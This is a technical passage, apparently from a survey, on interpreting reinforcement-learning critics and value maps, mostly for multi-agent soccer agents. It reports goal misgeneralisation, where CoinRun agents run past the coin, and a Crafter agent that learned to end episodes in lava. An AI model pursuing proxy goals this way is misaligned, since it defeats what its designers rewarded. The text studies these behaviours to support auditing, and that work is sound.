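When the new players are available, the experimenter can instead have them play with the original agents, with all policies frozen, and train a new critic on those games. If the new critic's map differs from the original critic's by more than the maps of two critics trained on the same games would differ, the difference reflects the change of players.

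## Does a value map show what the agents intend?

Even a perfectly accurate critic only estimates returns. Li and colleagues go further when they read the high values on their soccer maps as places where the agents want to be and conclude that the maps illustrate "many of the intended strategies". They seem to reason that if the critic gives a position a high value, the player wants to be there, and going there is therefore part of its strategy. We can test this reasoning by itself if we assume that the critic's outputs match the true returns for the players in the game.

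### Wanting and intending

Saying that a player wants something can mean only that the player would be better off with it. If a player's interests are just its rewards, an accurate value map shows what it wants in this sense. For example, any attacker would be better off if the opposing goalkeeper wandered over to the corner flag, and a map of value across the goalkeeper's possible positions would show this, even though the attacker may be doing nothing to bring it about.

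Intending an outcome takes more than valuing it. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes an intention as a state of affairs that an agent aims at and commits to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome of an agent's action as intended if guaranteeing the same outcome for some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one of its examples, a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. The robot didn't intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery wouldn't make withholding surgery as good as operating.

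The same test works for a pass. Say passing to Blue 2 is worth 50 to Blue 1 and dribbling is worth 30. The pass gets the ball to Blue 2 and also draws a red defender out to the wing. If dribbling were certain to draw the defender out too, it would be worth 33, which is still less than the pass. If dribbling were certain to end with the ball at Blue 2's feet, it would be worth 50, the same as the pass. Blue 1 therefore intended to get the ball to Blue 2 but not to move the defender. A map of the defender's position would still show higher values on the wing, because having the defender there adds some value.

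The calculation assumes that Blue 1's only goal is its training reward. Whether this is true is part of what an interpreter is trying to find out, so the test can't settle the question using only the critic's values.

### What a player can reach, and what it collects on the way

A value map compares positions as if someone had lifted the player and put it down in each of them. A player has to choose between actions, and the worth of an action is

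Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γV(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The map leaves out r, and most of the positions on it can't be the next state.

In the corridor game with agent 2 on cell 3, agent 1's map is flat from cell 3 onwards. If agent 1 is on cell 3 too, the map shows no gain from moving. But agent 2 is about to step to cell 2. If agent 1 steps to cell 4 at the same time, the next state has a value of 0.9, so moving is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it stays, the next state has a value of 0.81, so staying is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Agent 1 should move, but the map can't show this because it keeps agent 2 on cell 3.

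The farther a value peak is from an agent, the less reliably it shows what the agent intends. Haarnoja and colleagues' humanoid robots would take more than three seconds and 130 decisions to reach a peak 2 metres away. By then the ball and the opponent will probably have moved, and the peak may have moved too. A map of value across ball positions is even less like a plan, because a player can move the ball only when it is close enough to kick it.

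Interpreting a value map without considering the reward can reverse the conclusion about what an agent intends. In Crafter, a survival game, Naderi and colleagues took observations from early and late in 10,000 episodes and swapped the inventories. For 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the critic's output in both the early and the late observation. At the stage of training they studied, the agent made a stone pickaxe in every measured episode, but someone who took low values as a sign of what the agent avoids would conclude that it avoids collecting tools.

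This is consistent, because the game gives a reward of 1 when the agent first makes the pickaxe. If the value is 8 before and 7.5 after, and γ is 0.99, making the pickaxe is worth 1 + 0.99 × 7.5 = 8.43, while waiting a step is worth 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. The agent therefore does better by moving to the lower-value state, because it receives the reward for making the pickaxe.

### When the actor has learned something else

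An interpreter could avoid these mistakes by working out the best action from the critic and the rewards. But the agent's actions come from the actor, which may not have learned to take that action.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version of CoinRun in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent still gets around well but no longer does what the reward was for.

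They then examined the critic on 950 images. Its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. Up to this point, the critic was a good guide to the actor's behavior, since both ignored the coin.

In the next experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's output peaked just before the wall, so an agent seeking high value should stop there, or come back if it overshot. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The actor seemed to have learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, even though the two shared most of their image-processing layers.

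No training level had a permeable wall, so the critic's values on levels with one may be inaccurate. The experiment doesn't show that the actor and critic disagree on ordinary levels. On those levels, "get the coin", "get to the wall" and "move right" all lead to the same behaviour, so an accurate value map would fit all three goals equally well. Reaching the coin also ended the level, so the actor never had to learn to stop.

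Another of their games shows how a value map could be accurate and still not show what the agent's goal is. The agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an accurate critic would give a high value to having one within reach. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. In training, nobody could have told from the value of a key whether the agent was collecting keys to open chests or just collecting keys.

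More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. The training objective may matter too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows mathematically that an agent can misgeneralise in this way even when its average return is close to the best possible. It proposes minimising the worst-case *regret* instead, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best available one. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

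All these agents played alone. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition depends on judging whether a system behaves more like a goal-directed agent or an unoptimised device, and they acknowledge that multi-agent systems don't fit this division naturally.

### Why the actor and critic need different information

An actor and a critic can differ for good reason, even on familiar states. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent should accept good parts and reject defective ones, and it gets the same reward for either correct decision.

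If the agent never makes a mistake, the value depends only on how many parts are left. With three parts left, a reward of 1 for each and no discounting, the value is 3 whether the next part is good or defective. A critic can therefore be exactly right without representing whether the next part is defective, even though that alone determines the agent's next action. If an interpreter changed the part from good to defective, the critic's output would stay the same, and the interpreter might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores defects.

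Garcin and colleagues tested whether trained networks specialise in this way by comparing agents whose actor and critic share a network with agents that have a separate network for each. For each network, they estimated the *mutual information* between its activations and several quantities, which is the amount of information the activations contain about each quantity. The table gives the change in mutual information from the shared network to the separate ones for PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun.

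| What the activations reveal | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is on | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments were successive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's network specialised in values and in how the game unfolds, and the actor's in information about actions. The second row looks like an exception, because nothing trained the separate actor to predict returns. Garcin and colleagues found that the agent now spent its time in situations that contained more information about value, and that the actor didn't extract a noticeably larger fraction of it. They infer that the critic influences which data the agent collects, through the advantages used to update the actor. This bias generally made the agents in their experiments perform worse.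 Some of what an agent does may therefore be a by-product of how its critic learned.

Like probes, these measurements can show that a network contains information, but not that it uses it. They also come from single agents and from algorithms that learn only from recent play. But the separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so a better shared network would not remove the reason to separate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that when the policy and value function share a network, training can favour one at the other's expense, leaving features that predict returns well but are poor for choosing actions.

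If only a team's centralised critic receives an opponent's position as input, moving that opponent may change the whole value map without changing the player's next action.

### Different maps for the same behaviour

Even if the actor has learned an optimal policy for its rewards, the agent's behaviour doesn't determine the value map, because different rewards can make the same policy optimal.

The standard example is *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for the states that end the game. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

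F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole game that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to the final state s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ[ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle cancels, and the last is zero because Φ is zero in the final state. The total depends only on where the game started. It follows that, for any policy,

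V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where the dashes mark the values with the extra rewards. All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

In the corridor, let Φ be 0.2 whenever agent 1 is on cell 4 or 5, except in the finishing position, where it is zero. With agent 2 on cell 3, agent 1's map changes as follows.

| Rewards | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
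|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| With shaping | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Agent 1's best move from cell 3 is still to cell 4, even though the new map peaks at cell 3. The peak is therefore easy to misread as the place where agent 1 wants to be. Moving to cell 4 earns an extra 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and leads to a state with a value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the move is worth 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.81. Staying is still worth 0.729. The map drops at cell 4 because the value there excludes the extra reward for reaching the cell but includes the 0.2 that the agent will lose at the finish.

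A designer could produce almost any map this way. For example, setting Φ equal to the original value function makes every value before the finish zero, so the map is blank, but the optimal policy does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result for single agents in 1999. With several agents, the result concerns *Nash equilibria*, joint policies in which no agent can increase its own expected return by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that the equilibria stay the same even if every agent has a different Φ. It also proves the converse, that any other form of shaping reward changes the equilibria in at least some games. Two team-mates could therefore have quite different maps of the same ball, although each plays the same equilibrium policy as it would without shaping.

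The theorem doesn't guarantee that training with the extra rewards will produce the same team. Many games have several equilibria, and *SAT-MARL* (2020) points out that shaping can make a team's performance better or worse. This matters less for interpretation, where we can keep the joint policy fixed and change only the rewards. Accurate critics for the two sets of rewards will then give different maps of the same play.

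*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same result to add rewards during training, so shaped critics do occur in practice. Reward changes that aren't based on potentials can also preserve the equilibria. *ARMS* (2026) shows that, when the environment has no randomness, a change preserves them if the old and new rewards rank each agent's possible games in the same order, given the other agents' policies.

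Researchers usually know the rewards because they wrote them, and if they know Φ, they can add it to the shaped map to recover the original. This makes maps from differently shaped critics comparable, but it doesn't recover the agent's plan, because the original corridor map also fails to show that agent 1 should leave cell 3.

It is better to compare the advantages of actions, since Φ cancels out of Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage of moving to cell 4 is 0.081 higher than that of staying, with or without the extra rewards. Shaping changes the colours on a value map, but it would not change arrows showing the best action at each location.

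### Which future does the number stand for?

Even when the rewards are known and the actor follows the critic closely, a value is an average that many different futures could produce. Suppose a soccer team gains 100 points for scoring and loses 100 for conceding. Ignoring discounting, a position worth 35 points might lead to scoring 35% of the time and never to conceding, or to scoring 60% of the time and conceding 25% of the time. The scorer could be the player with the ball or a team-mate.

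Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that when there is more than one optimal policy, no method can reliably use an agent's values after training to recover the outcome it expects. In their example, an agent starts in state s₀ and can go up to s₁ or down to s₂. In either place, one action ends the game with a reward of 2 and the other ends it with a reward of 1. Without discounting, the best route through either state is worth 2, so a value of 2 at the start is compatible with both plans.

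Their remedy is to record the expected outcomes during training. Besides its table of Q-values, the agent keeps a *belief map* H. For each state and action, H lists how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action afterwards, with later visits discounted. Whenever the algorithm updates Q(s, a), it makes a matching update to H:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

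Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) counts the visit that has just happened, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and summing always gives Q(s, a). In the example, an agent that plans to go up has one expected visit to s₁ and none to s₂, and an agent that plans to go down has the reverse. Both agents have a Q-value of 2, but their belief maps differ.

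Yau and colleagues tried this on three tasks: playing blackjack, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a taxi to collect and deliver a passenger. In the taxi task, the belief maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes. In blackjack, they trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past hands. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, which explained why it stopped too early.

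The impossibility result rules out only predicting the future from the values alone. Anyone who also has the policy and a simulator can run rollouts and see which route the agent takes. Yau and colleagues reply that the outcomes in rollouts can differ from what the agent learned to expect, which belief maps show. The blackjack agent, for example, had wrong expectations, and these explained its behavior.

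The claim that a belief map shows intention is harder to accept. The taxi expects to pass through every square on its route, and a soccer player may expect its pass to draw a defender out of position. Under the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent can expect an outcome without intending it. The belief map shows the expected futures that a value map leaves out, but someone still has to work out which parts of those futures the agent acted to bring about.

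The method is also harder to apply to large problems. Its guarantee holds only for tables, not for neural networks, because networks start from random weights. Yau and colleagues warn that with networks the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. In three-a-side soccer, six players and a ball on a grid of only 100 squares have 10¹⁴ combinations of positions. Yau and colleagues suggest recording a few recognisable concepts instead of whole states. For soccer, these could be events such as a pass to a particular team-mate or a shot by a particular player. The record would still describe games with the training partners. Yau and colleagues note that mismatches between training and later use are especially common in multi-agent systems, where the other agents can change their behaviour.

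### What agreement with behaviour adds

However, the actor's updates depend on the critic's values, so an agent that has trained for a long time against a reasonably accurate critic should mostly do what the critic and the rewards favour. If we observe this behaviour, the simplest explanation is that training reinforced it because of the returns the critic predicted. Values and behaviour are linked even more closely in a Q-learning agent, which chooses actions by comparing their values.

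This defence of a value map is fair but limited. It needs evidence about behaviour as well as the map, such as Haarnoja and colleagues' finding that the robot walked to the area of high value between the ball and its own goal. It also applies only to the kinds of situation that were common in training. Finally, an interpreter usually examines the last critic, whereas the actor learned from a long series of earlier ones.

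Naderi and colleagues report a case in which value and behaviour agree fairly well. Their Crafter agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, which kills it without any negative reward, whereas each point of health lost gives a reward of -0.1. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's output was negative in 71.84% of cases, so by the critic's estimate, ending the game at zero was better than carrying on. In 99.2% of cases, the agent was also low on food, water or energy. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped.

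The retraining is the most convincing evidence, because changing the supposed cause also changed the behaviour. The 71.84% is harder to interpret. Low supplies could lead to both negative values and walks into lava without either causing the other, so we would also want to know how often the output was negative when the agent stayed out of the lava. Moreover, if the policy were certain to enter the lava on the next step, the correct value would be zero. A negative output therefore means either that the policy might have carried on instead or that the critic was slightly too pessimistic.

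Naderi and colleagues describe the agent as depressed and say that it took "the coward's way out". Their evidence supports the plainer claim that training reinforced ending the game early when the expected future rewards were negative. This is still useful to learn from a critic, whether or not the agent intended anything.

### Auditing agents through their critics

If critics can reveal such problems, it may make sense to check the critics before anyone relies on an agent, as Naderi and colleagues suggest. They cite recent cyberattacks by autonomous AI agents as a reason for urgency. An auditor would change one feature of a situation at a time and look for features that affect the predicted return more than they should. Naderi and colleagues hope to find dangerous shortcuts this way before the shortcuts consistently influence what the agent does.

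*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) argues for examining an agent's objective instead of its behaviour, because a capable agent's goals may be much simpler than its methods. For example, a passenger who can't predict any of a local driver's turns can still predict that they will arrive at the airport. The paper studies reward functions that a network learned from examples. These are closer to an agent's objective than a critic is, because a critic's output also depends on how well the agent plays and who its co-players are.

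Their experiments show the promise of such an audit and its main weakness. In one grid world, an agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. The learned reward function seemed correct, but altered images revealed that it output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This worked because the agent covers the block on reaching it. In a new version with a block in both corners, the outputs were badly wrong: around 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet agents trained on these outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave the highest output.

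The audit found a flaw that made almost no difference to behaviour in that environment but could matter a great deal in another. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks. The faulty reward function would encourage the agent to seek out that object. An auditor who finds something odd in a critic likewise has to work out in which environments it would change what the agent does.

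The opposite error is more worrying for safety. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a critic can predict returns accurately even if the actor has learned to move right regardless of the coin. An audit of that critic on those levels would find nothing wrong. Auditing critics is therefore better for finding unwanted incentives, like the one that led to the lava, than for showing that an agent has the right goal.

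This kind of audit also needs a critic, which developers may discard after training unless they decide in advance to keep it. Some methods for training language models, such as the group comparisons that Yan and colleagues used for Diplomacy, never have a critic. If four games in a group have returns of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the algorithm reinforces the choices made in the first and last games because their returns are above the group's average of 0.5. That average applies only to the group's starting conditions, so an auditor has no network to use to evaluate a different position.

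Such a model still has a value function, because it has an expected return from every position. An auditor could estimate it by running many continuations from the same position, or by freezing the model and training a new critic on its games. Either estimate would show how well the finished model tends to do from that position, but it can't show what training reinforced, because it played no part in training. The training records would be better evidence of that, since they show which games scored above their group's average and what the model did in them.

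## How can an interpretation of a critic be tested?

An interpretation of a critic can be tested by predicting how the critic's output should change from one state to another, then checking the prediction on many states. This is a better test than fitting an explanation to a value map of one moment, because many explanations can fit the same map. Naderi and colleagues used this method with their Crafter agent in October 2026. That agent plays alone, but the method also works for a critic that receives several players' positions.

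### Expected orderings

Naderi and colleagues call such a prediction an *expected ordering*. They test one as follows.

1. Choose a set of recorded states, such as moments when the agent faces a diamond.
2. Make altered versions of each state, for instance with and without the diamond.
3. Use the rules of the game to predict which version should have the highest value, or a longer ranking.
4. Run the frozen critic on every version.
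5. Count a success if the outputs are in the predicted order. A tie counts as a failure.
6. Divide the number of successes by the number of states.

They collected 10,000 new episodes, about 9.4 million steps, from the agent as it was after 10 billion steps of training.

| Test | Predicted ordering | States | Success rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A diamond with an iron pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
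| Iron | Iron with a stone pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | A ripe plant beats an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventory swap | The late inventory lowers the value of both the early and the late observation | 10,000 | 89.06% | 25% |
| Water | Nearby water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |

The paper gives no chance levels, and those in the last column assume that the critic's outputs for the versions of a state are unrelated random numbers. Each of four combinations is then equally likely to have the highest value. In the inventory swap, two comparisons must both have the predicted result, so the chance level is ½ × ½. In the water test, a particular one of four differences must be the largest and also above zero, so the chance level is ¼ × 15/16.

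Real networks don't behave like random numbers, however. An untrained network might happen to give a higher output for a ripe plant in nearly every state and score close to 100%, or a lower output in nearly every state and score close to 0%. The 50% is an average over many such networks, so the 1,870 successes with plants are not independent evidence that the critic learned about ripeness. The inventory test has a similar problem. A critic whose output always moves in the same direction when the inventory changes will pass or fail both comparisons together, which raises the chance level to about 50%.

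Naderi and colleagues ran the tests for collecting items on versions of the critic saved at different stages of training. The success rates were noisy early on but rose as the agent became able to collect the item, which suggests that the orderings come from learning.

### Limits of the Crafter tests

The main agent comes from a single training run, with random seed 50. The 95% confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.92% to 96.27%, covers only the variation between episodes. An agent trained from another seed could score very differently.

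The states also come from successful play. For the diamond, iron and plant tests, Naderi and colleagues took the moment just before the agent first collected the item, so the results don't show how the critic values a diamond that is further away or that the agent never reaches. In these three tests, the original recorded state should always have the highest value, and all the other versions are edited. A critic that gave lower outputs to anything unfamiliar would therefore pass even if it had not learned what a pickaxe is for. Adding a diamond to recorded states that lack one would test for this. The inventory swap avoids the problem, because the recorded state should have the higher value in one comparison and the lower value in the other.

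The replacement objects can also affect the critic's estimate. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can mine too, and ripe plants with unripe ones, which may ripen later. Repeating the test with several replacements would show how much the choice affects the result.

Finally, the method has trouble with abundant resources. The agent needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, so stone should be worth more to an agent that has one. The critic usually gives the opposite order, although the agent collected stone in every measured episode. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's output tending to fall as the inventory grows. But the expected order may be wrong. An agent without a wooden pickaxe can usually still earn the reward for making one, so its expected return could be higher. An order based on the rules is a hypothesis about returns, and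 it needs to be checked too.

### A claim about a pass

Suppose a soccer critic gives a high value when Blue 2 is in one area of the pitch, and someone explains that Blue 2 moves there to receive a pass. To test this explanation, an experimenter first has to turn it into a prediction that could be wrong.

Suppose Blue 1 has the ball on the line between the centres of the two goals. Two spots, one on each side of this line, are equally far from the ball and from the goal. A red defender blocks the pass to one of them. If the explanation is right, the critic's output should be higher with Blue 2 on the open spot. When the experimenter moves the defender to block the pass to that spot instead, the output should be higher with Blue 2 on the spot that was blocked before. A critic whose output is always higher with Blue 2 on the right-hand side of the pitch will fail one of these two comparisons.

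The experimenter should write down this ordering and the success rate that would count as support, such as 70%, before running the critic. The table lists further checks.

| Check | Expected if the explanation is right | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Many states | The ordering holds in most of them | The first map was a special case, or the critic responds to something else |
| Rollouts | The team's actual return is also higher with Blue 2 on the open spot | The critic is wrong about these states |
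| Blue 2's movement | Blue 2 runs to the open spot more often than to the blocked one | The spot is valuable, but the actor hasn't learned to use it |
| A Blue 1 that can't pass to Blue 2 | The open spot loses its advantage in rollouts | The advantage comes from something else, such as drawing a defender away |
| Other seeds and checkpoints | The pattern recurs, and appears around the time the team starts passing | The pattern is specific to one network, or has another origin |
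| Untrained critics | They rarely match the trained critic's score | The network's design or inputs could explain the result |
| A distance-to-ball rule | It predicts Blue 2's movement less well than the map does | The map adds nothing to a much simpler explanation |

The experimenter should choose the states by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the first moment in each game when Blue 1 has controlled the ball near the middle for half a second, whether or not a pass followed. The rule should take only one moment per game because neighbouring moments are almost identical. With 400 states, the 95% margin of error on the success rate is at most about 5 percentage points. The experimenter should drop any edited state that is too unlike the critic's training data.

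### What rollouts cost

In a rollout check, the experimenter restarts the simulator from the edited state, lets the frozen policies play on and records the return. The rewards, discount factor and mix of opponents have to match those the critic trained on. For simplicity, suppose the only thing that matters is winning, and the team wins 60% of games with Blue 2 on the open spot and 50% with Blue 2 on the blocked one. With 400 rollouts from each, the standard error of the difference is

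√(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.035

The true difference of 0.10 is almost three times the standard error, so 400 rollouts will usually detect it.

Checking a whole map this way takes a lot of simulation. An 80-by-80 map has 6,400 cells, so 400 rollouts per cell makes 2.56 million rollouts. If each lasts 30 seconds, the length of a full MARLadona game, checking one map of one moment takes 889 days of simulated soccer. Even then, the highest measured win rate would be unreliable. If the true win rate were 50% everywhere, chance alone would raise the highest of the 6,400 measured rates to about 59%. The experimenter should therefore choose which cells to compare before seeing the rollouts, or run new rollouts for the cell with the highest rate.

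Sampling keeps the number of rollouts manageable. The claim about the pass concerns only two spots and applies to soccer positions in general, so testing it doesn't require 400 rollouts from one moment. Running one rollout per spot from each of 400 different moments takes 800 rollouts in total. The standard error of the average difference is still about 0.035, and the result now covers 400 moments, though it isn't reliable for any one of them.

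The experimenter can check a whole map roughly by running one rollout from every cell and sorting the cells into ten equal groups by the critic's output. Each group then has 640 rollouts, enough to measure its average win rate with a standard error of at most 0.02. If the groups with high outputs have no higher win rates than the others, the map is not informative about winning. The experimenter can instead look for errors in particular areas by testing one cell in each 10-by-10 block with 400 rollouts. This takes 25,600 rollouts, 1% of the number needed to test every cell this way, but it can miss a peak narrower than a block.

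Testing a critic with rollouts takes far less computation when neither the game nor the policies are random, because each state needs only one rollout. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests a trained Q-network this way in a game between two simulated cars, where an attacker tries to reach a target before a defender catches it. The researchers ran the network from 15⁶ starting states, about 11.4 million. The false-success rate, for states where the network wrongly predicted that the attacker would reach the target, was 23.3%, and the false-failure rate was 6.7%. With only one car, the false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9%, depending on how sharply the car could turn.

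The choice of starting states affects which errors such a check can detect. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a cart to a target while an adversary disturbed it and two other carts got in the way. They ran 1,000 rollouts for each of three networks, starting only from states where the network predicted success. The predictions were right in 85.4%, 88.4% and 91.3% of rollouts. The most accurate network had the strongest penalty against high values, and it predicted success in 17.5% fewer states than the network with no penalty. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from predicting success less often, and rollouts that start only from predicted successes can't show how many winnable states it misclassified as failures.

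### Does the actor agree?

An experimenter can test the critic by running rollouts from edited states. To test whether Blue 2 makes the run, the experimenter first records, in the unedited games, whether Blue 2 gets closer to the open spot or the blocked one over the next second. Blue 2 might be heading to the open spot anyway, so the experimenter also needs to move the defender to the other side and check whether the run changes with it.

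Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, propose a more general measure. They studied AlphaZero on three board games with known solutions. For each legal move a, they took the network's value v(s′ₐ) for the position that would follow, and turned these values into a second policy:

π_v(a | s) = exp v(s′ₐ) / [ sum of exp v(s′_b) over all legal moves b ]

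They then measured how far AlphaZero's own policy π was from it, using the *KL divergence*, which is zero only when the two are identical:

D = Σ π(a | s) · log[ π(a | s) / π_v(a | s) ]

AlphaZero learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly when it could search ahead, but in some positions its policy chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues also trained a version from random starting positions so that it met every position many times. This version's values had almost no large errors but still disagreed strongly with its policy. A critic can therefore pass a rollout check and fail an agreement check, so an interpreter needs both.

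D is hard to interpret on its own because it isn't zero even when the policy always picks the move with the highest value. Suppose one move wins (value 1), one loses (value −1), and the policy always picks the winning move. The formula gives that move a probability of only 0.88, so D is 0.13. With eight losing moves instead of one, the probability falls to 0.48 and D rises to 0.73, although the policy still always picks the winning move. For a soccer player with a fixed list of actions, it is simpler to count how often the actor's most likely action also has the highest r + γV(s′). The experimenter has to average r + γV(s′) over what the other players might do in the same step.

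### Changing the players

To test whether passing makes the open spot valuable, the experimenter can repeat the rollouts while preventing Blue 1 from kicking towards Blue 2 and leaving the rest of Blue 1's policy unchanged. If the win rate from the open spot falls from 60% to 50%, while the rate from the blocked spot stays at 50%, passes account for the advantage.

This explains the spot's value but not why Blue 2 goes there. To test whether Blue 2 goes there to receive a pass, the experimenter can train a new team under the same conditions, except that Blue 1 can never pass to Blue 2. If Blue 2 still learns to make the run, receiving a pass was probably not the reason for it. Naderi and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they added an extra penalty for dying. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it is the only check described here that changes what the agent was rewarded for learning.

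Stronger opponents can also change the result. In the two-car game, the researchers kept the attacker's learned policy and tried up to 59,049 sequences of actions for the defender from each starting state. In 33% of the sampled states where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports that two learned pursuers caught an evader controlled by a standard planning method in 88% of runs, but a learned evader in only 42%. Researchers therefore need to report the opponents used in a rollout as well as the position.

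### Seeds and simple baselines

Training runs take a lot of compute, so researchers often analyse just one. For example, Khlifi and colleagues used ten seeds to compare the returns of their algorithms but only one to study the agents' behaviour. Even finding a pattern in five out of five runs is weak evidence that nearly all runs would show it. If only 55% of all runs had the pattern, five out of five would still show it about one time in twenty. For ten out of ten runs, the same chance corresponds to a pattern found in 74% of all runs.

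Critics trained from different seeds can also make the same mistake. On a 4-by-4 version of tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues found 10,241 endgame positions to which three separately trained AlphaZero networks all gave badly wrong values. If several critics show the same pattern for the open spot, the pattern is probably typical of that training method, but the rollouts are still needed to check that it is correct.

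Untrained critics have random weights, like the networks used to check saliency maps, and take almost no compute to test because they need no training and no games. One isn't enough, since it may pass or fail nearly every ordering by luck. A hundred would give a distribution to compare with the trained critic's score. If 30 of them score as well as the trained critic, its score is weak evidence of learning.

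As a baseline, the distance-to-ball rule predicts that Blue 2 will run towards the ball, while the critic's map suggests that it will run to the highest-valued place within reach. Both may be right most of the time, because good positions are often near the ball, so the informative cases are those where the two predict clearly different directions. If Blue 2 follows the map in 70% of these cases, the map contains information that the rule lacks, but if it runs towards the ball in 70%, the rule is the better and simpler explanation. Other rules, such as running towards the goal or away from the nearest opponent, can serve as baselines in the same way.

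### Games with exact values

Some games are simple enough to calculate the true value without rollouts. In a matrix game, where the agents choose once and receive a payoff, the expected return is the sum of every payoff multiplied by its probability. Take the 3-by-3 game in which the team gets 8 if both agents play action 1, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If each agent independently plays action 1 half the time, the value is

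0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × (−12) + 0.25 × 0 = −4

A correct critic for these policies outputs −4, although the best joint action is worth 8. An exact solution of a game usually gives the value under perfect play, so a critic can differ from that value either because the critic is wrong or because the agents play badly. Rollouts with the agents' own policies help distinguish these two causes.

For pursuit and evasion in continuous space, the value under perfect play satisfies the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*. This equation relates the way the value changes with the time left to the way it changes with the players' positions, assuming that both always make their best move. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, used a game whose exact solution is a short formula. The pursuer moves at speed 1.2 and the evader at speed 1, and the pursuer catches the evader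 when their distance d falls to 0.08. With time τ left to play, the value is the time until capture, or τ if there isn't enough time:

V = min( τ, (d − 0.08)/0.2 )

At a distance of 0.88, for example, capture takes 4 units of time.

Jimenez and colleagues trained networks to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen points, without showing them the solution. In all 30 runs, one common type of network satisfied the equation closely but learned the wrong values. In the median run, its learned value was within 5% of the true value in only 44% of states when the players moved on a circle, 33% in two dimensions and 16% in four. Another type, which received the distance between the players as an input, was accurate in all 30 runs.

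The wrong solutions have extra folds. On the circle, for example, the value can rise from 0 at distance 0.08 to 2 at distance 0.48, then fall back to 0 at distance 0.88. This function has the slope the equation requires everywhere except at the corners, and random test points almost never land on a corner, so the training error stays small. A map of the function would wrongly show an evader at 0.88 being caught at once. These networks learned from an equation instead of from play, so the percentages don't carry over to reinforcement learning critics, but a critic can similarly have wrong values despite a low temporal-difference error.

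Jimenez and colleagues also detected the folds without knowing the solution. Outside the capture zone, the true value in this game can have peaks but no sharp valleys, so they compared the output at each point with the average of the outputs on either side. At a fold like the one at 0.88, the average exceeds the output by far more than the true value allows. An interpreter who knows a similar fact about a game, such as that mirrored positions must have equal values, can use it the same way.

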